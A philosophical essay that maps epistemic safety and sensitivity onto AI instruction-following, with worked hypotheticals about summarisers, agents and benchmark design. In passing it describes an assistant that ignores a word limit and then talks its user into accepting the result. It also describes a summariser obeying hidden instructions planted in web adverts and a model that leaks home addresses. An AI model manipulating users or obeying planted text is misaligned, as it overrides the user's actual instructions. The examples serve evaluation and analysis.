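*Anti-Luck Virtue Epistemology* (Pritchard 2012) describes a case in which Mathema multiplies 12 by 13 on a broken calculator that produces answers at random, and concludes that the answer is 156. Mathema is right by luck, but Sosa's condition counts the belief as safe because 12 × 13 is 156 in every possible world, so nobody could have believed it falsely.

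Instructions can be trivial in the same way. Suppose a user types "write as much or as little as you like, about anything". Every response satisfies this, so every system has same-instruction safety, even a program that prints random letters. An instruction that some responses would violate can also be trivial for a particular system. For example, a program whose output always stops at 500 words cannot easily break a limit of 10,000 words.

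A faulty summariser offers an even closer parallel to Mathema's belief. Suppose it picks a length at random between 5 and 300 words, and happens to pick 12. If the user could only have set limits of 50, 100, 150 or 200 words, a 12-word summary would have satisfied all of them. Like Mathema's belief, the response could not easily have been wrong, so the program has same-response safety. But its next summary could be 290 words long, which would exceed every one of those limits.

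Pritchard's solution is to also consider the beliefs Mathema could easily have formed. The calculator could just as easily have shown 157, and Mathema would have believed that. In the formulation given in *A Dilemma for Globalized Safety* (Zhao, 2021), a belief is safe only if every belief the person forms on the same basis in nearby worlds is true. Williamson's version also includes beliefs formed on similar bases, but only beliefs in propositions close to the original one.

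Global safety fixes the same problem for instructions. The random-length summariser could easily have broken a 50-word limit, and the random-letter program would fail almost any ordinary request. But this fix works only if users could easily have given other instructions. If "write as much or as little as you like, about anything" were the only instruction anyone could easily have typed, the random-letter program would be globally safe too.

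Luck may be the wrong diagnosis for such cases. Roland and Cogburn (2024), in *Pritchard’s Epistemology and Necessary Truths*, argue that Pritchard's account still goes wrong on necessary truths, and that treating safety as a condition against risk, as Pritchard (2020) does in *Anti-risk virtue epistemology*, does not help. They raise the possibility that the problem is a lack of what they call doxastic success, meaning success in believing, rather than luck or risk. A similar diagnosis is plausible for an empty instruction, because no system can show that it follows an instruction that gives it nothing to get right.

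### Which other instructions count

No system could meet global safety if every instruction counted, since any system would fail at something, but it is hard to say which instructions should count. Zhao discusses a case in which Mia asks a customer in a bar how a football match ended. The customer knows it was a tie and says so. The bar's regulars are reliable about who won, lost or tied, but often wrong about exact scores, and the customer could easily have given Mia a score instead. Mia seems to know the match was a tie, although she could easily have picked up a false belief about the score from the same source.

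Similarly, a program might be excellent at staying under 100 words and poor at writing exactly 100. If "exactly 100 words" counts as a relevant instruction, its compliance with "at most 100 words" is unsafe. A defender of global safety could say that the exact-count instruction isn't relevant, much as defenders of Williamson's version might say that two propositions are close only if they answer the same question. But they would then need to justify excluding that instruction.

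Zhao argues that no line will give the right verdict in every case, and uses two stories to show it.

Roger asks his friend Novak, who works for the intelligence service MI6, whether MI6 secretly keeps brains in vats and feeds them artificial experiences. Novak wrongly thinks that it does, and lies to keep the secret, so Roger comes to believe, truly, that it does not. Roger is right by luck, because Novak's lie happened to cancel out his mistake. But MI6 could not easily have been keeping such brains, and Novak is reliable on every other topic. Roger's belief therefore counts as unsafe only if he could easily have got a false belief from Novak. He could have, because if he had asked what Novak himself believed, Novak would have claimed to believe that MI6 keeps no such brains, and Roger would have been wrong about what Novak believes.

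Stella is a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it from reliable sources, because she thinks she should teach what the evidence supports. Her pupils learn from her that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*, and most philosophers would say that they know it. But her school requires her to say that she believes what she teaches, so her pupils could easily have formed a false belief about what she believes, just as Roger could about Novak. Zhao says the theory gets one of the two cases wrong however it treats such beliefs. If they count against safety, the pupils lack knowledge, and if they don't, Roger's belief is safe.

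The same dilemma arises for instructions. Suppose one summariser has two faults. It reads every limit as half its true value, and then writes twice as many words as it means to. Given a limit of 100, it reads 50, aims for 45 and writes 90. A second summariser reads and follows limits correctly, but a display fault makes it report half the true limit. Both keep to every limit, and both would answer "50" if given a limit of 100 and told to state it.

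The first program seems to work by accident, whereas the second is competent apart from its display. Yet neither program is globally safe if the instruction to state the limit counts, and both are if it doesn't. Choosing other instructions won't help distinguish them, because the two programs behave the same way as far as a user can tell. An engineer could tell them apart by repairing one of the first program's two faults, which would make it fail. But the repair would change the program's method, which safety holds fixed.

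One might deny that the first program is lucky, because two faults that always cancel make for a design that is odd but works. Zhao considers the same reply about Roger and thinks it will persuade only people who already define luck in terms of nearby worlds. The reply seems stronger for the program, because its faults cancel on every request, while Novak's mistakes cancel on a single question.

### Knowledge without safety

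Other critics argue that safety is too strong, because people can know things they could easily have got wrong. In a 2005 case by Juan Comesaña, Andy is giving a Halloween party and has posted Judy at a crossroads to send guests down the left road. Andy does not want Michael to come. If Judy sees Michael, she must give him the same directions and then phone Andy, who will move the party to a house down the right road. A guest seriously considers dressing up as Michael, decides against it at the last moment, and gets directions from Judy. Comesaña says the guest knows where the party is, although the same directions could easily have been wrong.

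Bogardus (2012), in *Knowledge Under Threat*, replies that this belief is safe after all. The guest was in danger of error while choosing a costume, but the danger had passed by the time they spoke to Judy. Similarly, someone who finds a gas mask just before poison gas fills the room has a narrow escape, but can breathe safely once the mask is on. *Safety*, a chapter of *Basic Knowledge and Conditions on Knowledge*, gives a similar reply and tests it by changing the story. If the guest made a real decision, that decision keeps them out of the costume in all close worlds. If they tossed a coin instead, there is still a close world in which the error occurs, and it becomes more tempting to say that they don't know where the party is.

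Bogardus then gives a case in which the danger is still present. Smith's office has the most accurate clock in the world, which keeps time with a sensor that radiation can disrupt. Someone has left a radioactive isotope nearby that will decay at any moment and freeze the clock at 8:22. Smith always arrives between 8:20 and 8:25, and today walks in at 8:22. The isotope has not decayed yet, so the clock is still working, and Smith reads the time from it. Bogardus thinks Smith knows the time, even though in many nearby worlds the clock has already frozen and Smith arrives a little earlier or later.

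Some defenders of safety reply that Smith's belief is safe but not safely safe, meaning that it could easily have been unsafe. Bogardus answers that this would require two worlds with the same clock and the same threatening isotope, with Smith's belief safe in one and unsafe in the other. If nothing relevant differs between the two worlds, safety can't differ either. Bogardus compares Smith's method to a bridge with Godzilla rampaging nearby. The bridge is as sturdy as ever until Godzilla hits it, but it is not a safe way across.

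A different defence is to describe methods more narrowly. Williamson treats drinking pure water and drinking secretly doctored water as different bases for the belief that one is drinking pure water, even if the drinker can't tell them apart. By the same reasoning, reading a working clock and reading a frozen one would be different methods. The worlds with the frozen clock would then be irrelevant, and Smith's belief would be safe.

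Sosa eventually stopped requiring each belief to be safe. Comesaña, in *Sosa on Safety and Epistemic Frankfurt Cases*, traces the change to cases like one where you see a red surface in white light, but a jokester controls both and might as easily have shown you a white surface in red light. Sosa thinks you plausibly do know that the surface is red. He now requires a competence, a stable disposition that would not easily lead to false beliefs under the conditions normal for its use. Undetectably strange lighting is not normal for eyesight, so the jokester's other option doesn't prevent you from knowing.

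Comesaña compares the jokester to the neuroscientist in Harry Frankfurt's cases about moral responsibility. The neuroscientist would have made Abe decide to raise an arm if Abe had shown any sign of not doing so, but Abe raises it without help, and most philosophers hold Abe responsible. Like the neuroscientist, the jokester never intervened, so perhaps knowledge depends on what actually produced the belief. Comesaña warns against concluding that other possible worlds never matter, because whether someone has a competence depends partly on what would happen in them.

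### A competent system and a nearby hazard

Suppose the adjusting summariser runs on a server with a memory chip that could fail at any second. When the chip fails, it will corrupt stored numbers, and the program will read a limit of 100 as 800. A user asks for at most 100 words while the chip still works, so the program reads the limit correctly and writes 90 words. In many nearby situations the chip has already failed and the user gets 720 words, so the program lacks same-instruction safety.

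Like Smith's clock, the program did everything right and has no design fault. If "reliable" means "competent", it was reliable. But a user who had to send the summary to a printer without time to check it could not rely on this server, just as nobody should rely on the bridge when Godzilla is nearby. The two judgements are compatible but call for different remedies, and here the developer should replace the chip rather than change the program.

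A defender of safety could borrow Williamson's approach and treat the working chip as part of the method. The program would then count as safe, because every situation with a broken chip would involve a different method. But if we hold fixed every part that happened to work, we can no longer detect that one of them was about to fail, and detecting this was much of the reason for considering nearby situations. It is more useful for an engineer to count the program and its settings as the method and let the hardware vary.

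The verdict also depends on the kind of hazard. Suppose the article comes from a web page that shows a different advertisement each time it loads. Most of the advertisements contain hidden instructions for AI systems to ignore length limits, and the program would obey them. This time the page loads a harmless one. The hidden instructions did no more harm than the chip, but we are much less inclined to call the program competent here, because a program that reads web pages should be able to tell its user's instructions from text planted in an article.

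Sosa's appeal to normal conditions explains the difference if normal conditions for the program include working memory but not web pages free of hidden commands. But somebody has to decide which conditions are normal, and Comesaña notes that Sosa seems willing to define them as the ones in which the competence yields knowledge. The equivalent for a program would be to count any conditions in which it complies as normal, which would make every program competent. Developers can avoid this by listing, before testing, the conditions their system should cope with.

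Compliance can also be unsafe because the instruction itself could easily have changed. Suppose an administrator tells an agent to send a report at 3:00. The agent sends it, and one second later the administrator cancels the instruction. The cancellation could easily have come a second sooner, and the agent, which doesn't check for new messages before sending, would have sent the report anyway. The agent therefore lacks same-response safety. If the administrator hadn't thought of cancelling until a week later, the same action might have been safe.

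Zhao (2025), in *Safety and Future Dependence*, finds this sort of result hard to accept about knowledge. In Zhao's example, someone believes, a millisecond before Lincoln dies, that Lincoln is President. The belief is true, but Lincoln could easily have died a moment earlier. Williamson accepts that such a belief may not be knowledge, but Zhao objects that whether someone knows something now would then depend on what happens next. The result is easier to accept about the agent, which was already at fault at 3:00 because it was acting on an order without having checked that the order was still in force. The late cancellation only revealed that fault. A check just before sending would make most such failures less likely, although an administrator could always cancel between the check and the sending.

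## How the two conditions are related

Nozick's variation condition (if P were false, S would not believe it) and Sosa's safety condition (if S were to believe P, it would be true) are contrapositives, meaning each swaps the two halves of the other and negates both. In ordinary logic, a conditional is equivalent to its contrapositive. For example, if every square has four sides, then anything without four sides is not a square. But the two conditions are counterfactuals, which are not generally equivalent to their contrapositives.

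David Lewis showed this with a party that Olga attended and Boris did not. Boris wanted to go, and stayed at home only to avoid Olga. Olga would have gone all the more willingly if Boris had been there. Compare:

If Boris had gone, Olga would still have gone.

If Olga had not gone, Boris would still not have gone.

The conditional "If Boris had gone to the party, Olga would have gone" is true. Its contrapositive, "If Olga had not gone, Boris would not have gone", is false because, as *The Fallacy of Contraposition for Counterfactuals?* explains, Boris would happily have gone without Olga. Only a situation where Boris goes without Olga could make either conditional false. He does go without her in the closest situation where she stays at home, but in the closest situation where he goes, he has decided to put up with her, and she is there too.

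For instructions, the contrapositive of sensitivity is same-response safety:

¬Sat(*r*, *I*) □→ *R* ≠ *r*

*R* = *r* □→ Sat(*r*, *I*)

A mismatch is a situation in which the system gives the response *r* even though *r* breaks the instruction in force. Sensitivity rules out mismatches in the closest situations with a contrary instruction, however distant those situations are. Same-response safety rules out mismatches in all nearby situations, but not in more distant ones.

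### When one condition implies another

The derivations below use the definitions for instructions and are not in Lewis, Nozick or Sosa. As before, *N* is the set of nearby situations, and the method stays fixed. Let *C* be the set of closest situations with a contrary instruction. Suppose that distance alone decides what is nearby, so that any situation at least as close as a nearby one is also nearby. Then *C* is either entirely inside *N* or entirely outside it.

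If the user could easily have typed 50 instead of 100, *C* is inside *N*. In that case global safety implies strong sensitivity:

1. Take any situation *w* in *C*. The instruction there is contrary.
2. Since *C* is inside *N*, *w* is nearby.
3. By global safety, *R*(*w*) satisfies *I*(*w*).
4. So the system complies with the contrary instruction in *w*, and the same goes for every other situation in *C*.

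Same-response safety implies sensitivity, by contradiction:

1. Take any *w* in *C*, and suppose that the system gives the response *r* there.
2. Since *w* is nearby, same-response safety requires *r* to satisfy *I*(*w*).
3. But *I*(*w*) is contrary, so *r* does not satisfy it.
4. So the system does not give the response *r* in *w*.

Same-response safety does not imply strong sensitivity. The half-adjusting program, which writes 60 words under a limit of 50, changes its response without complying.

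Now suppose *C* is outside *N*, as with the office form that always fills in "100 words". The fixed-length program then has both same-response safety and global safety. But it would still write about 80 words if the office changed the form to 50, so it is not sensitive, and neither of the two implications holds.

A belief that some remote possibility is false can also be safe but insensitive. Alspector-Kelly, in *Epistemic Closure*, discusses your belief that you are not a brain in a vat. If you were one, you would have the same experiences and still believe that you were not, so the belief is insensitive. But it is safe, because such vats are far beyond current technology. Alspector-Kelly calls it vacuously safe and points out that it would be just as safe if you held it on the word of an astrologer. Holliday (2014), in *Epistemic Closure and Epistemic Logic I*, notes that a belief is automatically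 safe if it is true in every close world, however poorly the person's beliefs would match the facts in more distant worlds.

Same-instruction safety never implies sensitivity, wherever *C* lies. It covers only situations with the actual instruction, including the actual situation, so it guarantees that *r* satisfies that instruction. None of the situations it covers therefore has a contrary instruction. For example, the fixed-length program keeps to 100 words every time and would ignore a limit of 50, whether setting that limit took one keystroke or a new office form.

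Conversely, even strong sensitivity does not imply any form of safety. The program that keeps to its limit unless the article contains a long table of figures is strongly sensitive when today's article has no table, because the article is the same in the closest situations with a contrary limit. But the user could easily have pasted in an article with a table, so the program lacks same-instruction safety and global safety. Another program stays 20 per cent under any limit written in figures, but does not recognise limits written in words, and writes 80 words when it finds no limit. Given "at most 100", it writes 80 words, and it would have written 40 if the user had typed "at most 50", so it too is strongly sensitive. But if the user could also have typed "at most fifty", though slightly less easily, then there is a nearby situation in which the program writes the same 80 words and exceeds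 the limit, so it lacks same-response safety.

For a user who sets a new limit every day, proof of global safety would also establish strong sensitivity. It would not do so for an office that always uses the same form, so the office would have to test other limits before changing the form.

### Four systems and twenty prompts

Suppose an evaluator asks four systems to compare some phone contracts "as a table", and all four do. The evaluator then tries ten rewordings of the request, such as "in rows and columns", and ten contrary instructions that ask for a bulleted list or a single paragraph. The numbers in this table are invented.

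| System | Rewordings followed, out of 10 | Contrary instructions followed, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Full follower | 10 | 10 |
| Default complier | 10 | 0 |
| Brittle reader | 6 | 9 |
| Near-random system | 4 | 3 |

The default complier always writes tables. The brittle reader looks for the words "table", "list" and "paragraph", which appear in most of the contrary instructions but only some of the rewordings. The near-random system picks one of the three formats largely regardless of the request.

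If a reworded request counts as the same instruction, the results on rewordings provide evidence about same-instruction safety. The results on contrary instructions provide evidence about strong sensitivity, though they cover more than the closest contrary instruction. Safety allows no failures, so a perfect score on ten rewordings does not prove it. A system that followed only 74 per cent of rewordings would still get ten out of ten about one time in twenty.

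An evaluator measuring sensitivity in the ordinary sense would count how often the format changed, not how often it was right. Suppose three of the near-random system's seven failures on the ten contrary instructions were tables. The system then changed format on the other seven instructions, which looks responsive, but it also changed format on six of the ten rewordings, when it should have kept to a table. The full follower changes format on all ten contrary instructions and on none of the rewordings. A count of changes therefore means little without knowing how often the system changes format when the instruction still calls for the same one.

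Many benchmarks give each task a single prompt. If that prompt is picked at random from the ten rewordings, all four systems pass about one time in four. Over many similar tasks, the full follower and the default complier would each score 100 per cent, the brittle reader 60 per cent and the near-random system about 40 per cent. The default complier would rank level with the full follower, and far above a system that follows nine contrary instructions out of ten. If every prompt used the words "as a table", the brittle reader might score 100 per cent too.

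Adding contrary instructions helps, but not if the benchmark then reports a single average. With equal numbers of rewordings and contrary instructions, the brittle reader scores 75 per cent and the default complier 50. But the default complier scores higher once rewordings make up more than about 69 per cent of the prompts, so the designers' choice of mixture would determine which system ranked first. Reporting a separate score for each type of prompt avoids this, and would also show whether a developer had improved one score at the expense of the other, a trade-off that researchers have found in trained classifiers.

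### Closure and the red barn

Most instructions contain more than one requirement, and counterfactual conditions give odd results when requirements are combined. Epistemologists have encountered this problem in debates about closure, the claim that if you know P, and believe Q because P implies it, then you know Q.

In a medical example from Holliday, a student runs laboratory tests that distinguish one common condition from another with the same symptoms, and makes the right diagnosis. A very rare disease would have produced the same test results, but it makes people immune to the diagnosed condition, so the diagnosis plainly implies that the patient does not have the disease. If the patient had not had the diagnosed condition, they would have had the other common one, and the tests would have revealed it, so the diagnosis is sensitive. But if the patient had had the rare disease, the student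 would still have believed that the patient did not have it. If knowledge requires sensitivity, the student therefore knows the diagnosis but does not know that the patient is free of the rare disease.

Nozick and the philosopher Fred Dretske accepted results like this one. They could therefore say that you know you have hands even though you don't know that you are not a handless brain in a vat.

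Saul Kripke's red barn case is harder to accept. You are driving through countryside full of fake barns, though you don't know it. The fakes look just like real barns, but none is red. You see a real red barn. If no red barn had been there, you would not have believed there was one, because a fake would have been another colour. But if no barn had been there, you might well have seen a blue fake and believed it was a barn. So your belief that it is a red barn is sensitive, but your belief that it is a barn is not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Closure Principle* (2001), Dretske called it "an embarrassment" for a theory to allow that you know there is a red barn without knowing there is a barn.

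Tying sensitivity to the basis of the belief removes the mismatch. You believed both things because you saw something red that looked like a barn, which you would not have seen if no barn had been there, so both beliefs now pass. Alspector-Kelly thinks this restores closure in the wrong direction, because both beliefs should fail. In the original story, where fakes come in any colour, people usually say that you don't know you are looking at a barn. It is hard to see why the colour of the fakes should change that when you know nothing about them.

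"Red barn" passes the simple test because of its colour. A claim with two parts is false if either part is false, so the closest worlds where it is false are those where the part that could more easily have been false is false. Holliday proves that if beliefs in the two parts are sensitive, so is the belief in the whole, provided that the person believes whatever follows from their beliefs. The reverse does not hold, and the same is true of safety in its basic form.

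### An instruction with two parts

Suppose a law firm tells its summariser "at most 100 words and no client names", and it returns 90 words with no names. The program always stays ten per cent under the limit. It never prints a client's name, because its developers trained it only on anonymised documents.

A contrary instruction is one that this summary would break, either by its length or by leaving out names. The lawyers set different limits all day but hardly ever want names, so the closest contrary instruction is probably "at most 50 words and no client names". The program would have answered that with 45 words and no names, so it is sensitive, and even strongly sensitive, to the combined instruction. But if the lawyers had asked for at most 100 words with the clients' names, they would have got the same 90-word summary without names. The program is therefore not sensitive to the part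 about names, and the length limit hides this as the colour of the barn hid the fakes.

Inferring sensitivity to the whole instruction from sensitivity to its parts is more reliable. The closest situation where the system receives an instruction contrary to the whole is also the closest where it receives one contrary to at least one part. If the system is sensitive to that part, its response changes there. However, strong sensitivity to each part does not guarantee strong sensitivity to the whole. A different program might obey a new word limit, and obey a request to include names, yet mistakenly include a name whenever it has to keep a summary to 50 words.

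Whether safety avoids the law firm's problem depends partly on which requests are nearby. If the lawyers could fairly easily have asked for names, even if less easily than for another length, then the request "at most 100 words with client names" is nearby. The program would respond with its usual 90 words, so it lacks same-response safety and global safety even though it passes sensitivity. But if nobody could easily have asked for names, the program passes every form of safety, although it ignores half of the instruction.

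A program that has same-instruction safety for a combined instruction seems at first to have it for each part. If the program satisfies both demands in every nearby situation where the lawyers make them together, it satisfies each demand in those situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends closure for safe beliefs in much the same way, arguing that if a reason R would hold only where P is true, and P implies Q, then R would hold only where Q is true.

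This reasoning works only if the situations stay the same. A program might leave names out of short summaries but sometimes include them in long ones. It could then be safe for "at most 100 words and no client names" and unsafe for "no client names", since the lawyers could easily have asked for 500 words.

Alspector-Kelly describes a similar gap for beliefs. You watch your Lamborghini on a monitor, see that it is in parking spot 3b, and infer that nobody has stolen it. You could not easily have been wrong about where it is. But you could easily have lent it to a friend who, unknown to you, is a thief, and then you would have falsely believed that nobody had stolen it. A defender of safety can answer that you would have held that belief on a different basis. Alspector-Kelly then supposes that the monitor might easily have failed, and that the friend, while driving the car, would have assured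 you by phone that it was still in 3b. You would then have made the same inference. To save closure, the basis of the inferred belief has to include how you learned where the car was. Williamson suggests counting bases this way, but philosophers dispute whether it is reasonable.

A simpler remedy is for the evaluator to change one part of the instruction at a time. Four prompts would be enough for the law firm, each combining a limit of 100 or 50 words with either a ban on names or a request for them. The program trained on anonymised documents would fail both prompts that request names, however it handled the word limits.

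### Being safe from error

Some philosophers think the two conditions are not equally worth having. Piller (2019) argues in *Beware of Safety* that safety has no place in epistemology because it requires the world to fit our beliefs, whereas people who want the truth want beliefs that fit the world. In the same way, people who want comfortable shoes look for shoes that fit their feet. Someone who thinks a colleague drives a Ford could make the belief true by buying the colleague one, but Piller calls this cheating.

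Sensitivity concerns what a person would believe if the world were a certain way, while safety concerns whether a belief would be true if the person held it. Piller imagines a bridegroom who wakes on the day of his nine o'clock wedding, looks at a watch and believes that it is ten to nine. He badly wants to know the time, but he does not want this belief to be true, let alone true in all the nearby worlds where he holds it, as safety requires.

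Piller agrees that people want to be safe from error. In his view, this safety is a feature of a person, who achieves it by being sensitive to the relevant distinctions. Having safe beliefs is not enough. In another of Piller's examples, a brother notices an insult only if someone shouts obscenities in his face. Whenever he believes that someone has insulted him, he is right, and could not easily have been wrong. He still makes mistakes all the time, because he takes subtler insults for harmless remarks.

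Instruction-following has the same direction, since the response should fit the instruction. Consider an assistant that writes 300 words whatever the limit and then talks the user into accepting them. If the instruction is whatever the user wants by the end, and users nearly always give in, the assistant may be globally safe. But it is not sensitive, because it would still have given 300 words to a user who held out for 100. Piller would presumably liken this to buying the Ford. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the instruction at the time of the request.

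Safety theorists have a good reply to the wedding example. Sosa says that we can want not to believe something unless it is true, without wanting to believe it or wanting it to be true. Similarly, someone can want a smoke alarm to ring only when there is a fire without wanting a fire. Piller answers that Sosa still makes the mistake of defining safety for one particular belief. But Pritchard and Williamson had already widened safety to cover other beliefs that the person might have formed in the same way.

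With that change, the two sides are much closer than Piller's title suggests. Piller's sensitivity is weaker in one respect than Nozick's. It requires that the person would not easily get it wrong, whatever the world is like nearby, but it requires nothing in remote worlds. Piller concedes that this is closer to Nozick's adherence condition than to his variation condition. Piller prefers a version about abilities under normal conditions, since Usain Bolt can run fast even though he can't do so under water. For instructions, getting it right whichever nearby instruction one is given is global safety. Pritchard has suggested that sensitivity, understood in some such way, is equivalent to safety. Piller rejects this, but for instructions the remaining disagreement seems to be mostly about what to call the condition.

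The difference from Nozick's own condition matters more, because some important instructions would be given only in remote situations. Suppose an agent tidies a company's files every night, and nobody could easily have told it to shut down halfway through. Global safety does not cover the shutdown command, and neither does Piller's condition if it is limited to nearby situations. Nozick's condition covers remote situations only when no closer situation includes a contrary instruction, and here the closest contrary instruction is probably to leave one folder alone. The company would need to establish separately that the agent would shut down if told to, and to test that command directly.

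## Kinds of lucky compliance and what each condition says about them

The fixed-length summariser complies because a habit happens to match its instruction. A system without such a habit can still comply by luck if a second mistake cancels the first, its surroundings happen to be favourable, a random draw goes well, or a backup is in place to catch a failure. Epistemologists have a standard case for each of these, but their verdicts don't always apply to instruction-following.

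### Two errors that cancel

In *Stratified Virtue Epistemology*, Carter describes Roddy, a farmer who sees what looks like a sheep in a field and concludes that there is a sheep there. The animal is a big hairy dog, but a real sheep is standing behind it. Pritchard explains that such a belief is neither safe nor sensitive. The sheep could easily have wandered into the next field, and Roddy would still have believed that a sheep was in the field he was looking at.

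An agent that books meeting rooms can also be right by coincidence. A user in London asks it for a room at 3:00. The agent wrongly assumes the user means Paris time, which is an hour ahead, so it asks the calendar tool for 2:00. The tool has not adjusted for summer time and books every room an hour late, so the user gets a room at 3:00.

If both faults persist, this agent is strongly sensitive. If the user had asked for 4:00, the agent would have changed the time to 3:00 and the tool would have changed it back to 4:00. Roddy's belief is insensitive because the dog has nothing to do with the sheep, whereas the booked time still depends on the requested time because the two faults cancel out. A closer match for the dog would be a tool stuck on booking 3:00 whatever the agent sent. A user who asked for 4:00 would then have got 3:00, so the agent would not be sensitive at all.

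Safety depends on whether one of the faults could easily have been missing. If the tool's maker could easily have corrected the clock yesterday, there is a nearby situation where the user asks for 3:00 and gets 2:00. The agent then lacks same-instruction safety and global safety. It probably lacks same-response safety too, because with a corrected tool it would book 3:00 for someone who had asked for 4:00.

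But if neither fault could easily have been missing, the agent passes every form of safety. Vandenburgh, in *A Causal Safety Criterion for Knowledge*, finds the same weakness in a version of the sheep case where the decoy is a rock. If the land around the field is too harsh for sheep, the real sheep could not easily have been elsewhere, so the belief that there is a sheep in the field is safe even though the person who holds it is looking at a rock.

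### Lucky surroundings

Kripke's red barn case adapts an older one from Goldman's *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge* (1976). Henry is driving through the country with his son, naming what they pass, and points out a barn. It is a real barn and he sees it clearly, but the district is full of papier-mâché fakes. He has just arrived and has not come across one yet. Most people would say that Henry knows he is looking at a barn, until they hear about the fakes.

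Unlike Roddy, Henry doesn't mistake one thing for another. On Goldman's account, a person knows something only if they can tell it apart from the relevant alternatives. The barn in front of Henry could have been a fake in any district, but the fakes nearby make that possibility relevant. Goldman asks whether it would still be relevant if the only fakes were in Sweden, and leaves the question open.

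In an AI version, a lawyer asks an agent to open the signed lease. The folder holds nine files with the same name and layout. Eight are unsigned drafts, and the agent cannot read the scanned signature that marks the signed one. It opens the file at the top of the list, which happens to be the signed lease. The list puts the most recently viewed file first, and a colleague could easily have viewed a draft last. The agent therefore lacks same-instruction safety and global safety.

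Same-response safety depends on how we describe the response. If the response is "opens the top file", it could easily have been wrong, but if it is "opens this particular file", it complies in every situation where the lawyer wants the signed lease. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a similar difficulty about Henry. Suppose he believes of one particular building, "That is a barn." If a barn could not have been anything else, there is no world where this belief is false, so it meets Sosa's version of safety. Williamson and Pritchard can still call it unsafe, because Henry could easily have formed a false belief about a different building in the same way.

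The agent's sensitivity depends on which contrary instruction is closest. If the lawyer had asked for the electricity bill, the agent would have opened it. If the lawyer had asked for an unsigned draft, the agent might well have opened the same file. A case from Goldman shows why the request for the unsigned draft is the better test. Sam sees Judy in the street and recognises her, but Judy has an identical twin, Trudy. Whether Sam knows that it is Judy depends on what he would have believed if it had been Trudy, not on whether he can tell Judy from a stranger. An evaluator should similarly ask for similar files by description, because asking for the electricity bill would make the agent look more discriminating than it is.

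### One failure in a thousand

Pritchard describes Lottie, who holds a ticket in a fair lottery with very long odds. The draw has taken place, but she hasn't heard the result. She reasons from the odds that her ticket lost, and it did. Most epistemologists deny that she knows this. Her belief is insensitive, since she would have reasoned the same way if she had won. It is also unsafe, because only a few balls had to fall differently for her to win. Yet Lottie would know that she had lost if she had read the result in a reliable newspaper, even though a misprint is more likely than a win. Pritchard concludes that whether she knows depends on how little would have to change for her belief to be wrong, rather than on how probable the error is.

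At each step, a language model gives every possible next word or word fragment a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a user tells a model to answer only "yes" or "no", it might do so 999 times in 1,000 and add an explanation the other time. This model is more like the lottery than like Lottie. A user who assumes from the odds that the answer has the right form is like Lottie, while a user who looks at the answer is like the newspaper reader.

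If one random number decides whether the model adds an explanation, very little would have to change for it to fail. Because the failure is so close, the model lacks same-instruction safety even on Pritchard's version, which tolerates errors only when they are less close. The model may also lack strong sensitivity, because the closest situations where the user asks for an explanation include every possible draw, and in a few of them it may answer with a bare "yes". Almost every model that samples its output fails both conditions if they are applied strictly. To compare such models, an evaluator has to set a tolerable rate of failure, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do for tracking.

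Some failures that happen once in 1,000 runs are less close than this, though. A second model might fail on every request that contains a certain rare symbol and never on any other. If one request in 1,000 contains the symbol, the two models have the same failure rate, but only the second is safe for someone who would never type the symbol. Repeating a single request helps to tell them apart, since a model with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing on it would get through 3,000 runs without failing only about one time in twenty.

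A third model might fail only if ten 50/50 choices in a row all go the wrong way, a 1 in 1,024 chance. More has to change for this than for one unlucky draw, so the failure seems further away. Similarly, people readily say they know that sixty golfers will not all score a hole-in-one on the same hole. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a problem for measuring closeness by how much has to change. A lottery win requires seven balls to fall the right way, while a misprint requires only one technical glitch, so by that measure the newspaper reader is closer to error than Lottie is.

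Computers add a further complication because they usually calculate their "random" numbers from a starting number called a seed. A different seed can change all ten choices at once, so the failure is ten changes away if we count choices but only one if we count seeds. The seed determines the program's output, but an output can be determined and still not be safe from failure. Williamson gives the example of a ball balanced on the tip of a cone, which is not safe from falling even if the laws of nature fix everything that happens, because its starting conditions could easily have been slightly different. Similarly, a program that takes its seed from the clock could easily have had a different seed. If a developer fixes the seed permanently, the same request to the same program should always get the same answer, and a failure is nearby only if the user could easily have worded the request differently.

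Ochoa (2025), in *Safety, Lotteries, and Failures of the Imagination*, uses a different lottery to argue that closeness cannot explain what is wrong with Lottie's belief. Each planet in a vast federation chooses one digit of the winning number, through a process that takes nearly 5,000 years. On one planet, fungus grows over platforms of 16,000 square kilometres until a patch looks like a digit. Annie's ticket differs from the winning number in every digit, so a world where it wins is extremely remote. Her belief that it lost is therefore safe, but she seems to know that her ticket lost no better than Lottie does.

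One might reply that Annie could easily have held the winning ticket. Ochoa then changes the story so that families inherit their numbers, which an algorithm originally computed from their ancestors' genes. Ochoa thinks we must give up either the claim that luckily true beliefs are unsafe or the claim that beliefs like Lottie's are true by luck.

A developer could build something similar by taking seeds from a table of random digits printed decades ago and using each user's account number to choose the place in the table. If a user's place gives a good answer, failure is not a nearby possibility, even though the user got that place by chance. This seems less troubling than Annie's case, because the user wants a right answer and will always get one on that request. Annie wants to know whether she has won, and she has only the odds to go on.

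### A filter behind the model

In another of Pritchard's cases, Temp reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer whose reading fluctuates at random. A hidden helper controls the heating and makes the room match the reading whenever Temp looks. Temp's beliefs are always true and could not easily have been false. Pritchard thinks that they would satisfy any formulation of such a condition, but that Temp still doesn't know the temperature. The beliefs have the wrong "direction of fit", since the helper adjusts the room to match them. The assistant that writes 300 words and then talks its user into accepting them is lucky in much the same way.

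Developers more often use a backup that corrects the response. Suppose the company that keeps home addresses private uses a model that would reveal an address in one of every fifty conversations, and adds a filter that blocks any reply containing an address. Today the model withholds an address without the filter's help.

The model by itself lacks same-instruction safety. The deployment, meaning the model together with the filter, has it as long as the filter could not easily have missed an address. Customers use the whole deployment, but another business that licenses the model without the filter gets a model that lacks this safety.

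The safety of the deployment also depends on which leaks the filter misses. If the model reveals an address in one conversation out of 50 and the filter misses one leak in 100, whatever the leak looks like, an address gets out in one conversation out of 5,000. But the model may be most likely to reveal addresses written out in words, and the filter may miss those. In the worst case, the filter would catch nothing and an address would still get out in one conversation out of 50.

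The filter can also make the deployment less sensitive. If the company decided to let customers hear their own address, the model might follow the new rule while the filter went on blocking every address. The deployment would then not be strongly sensitive, even though the model was. The company could avoid this by deriving the filter's rule from the same instruction it gives the model.

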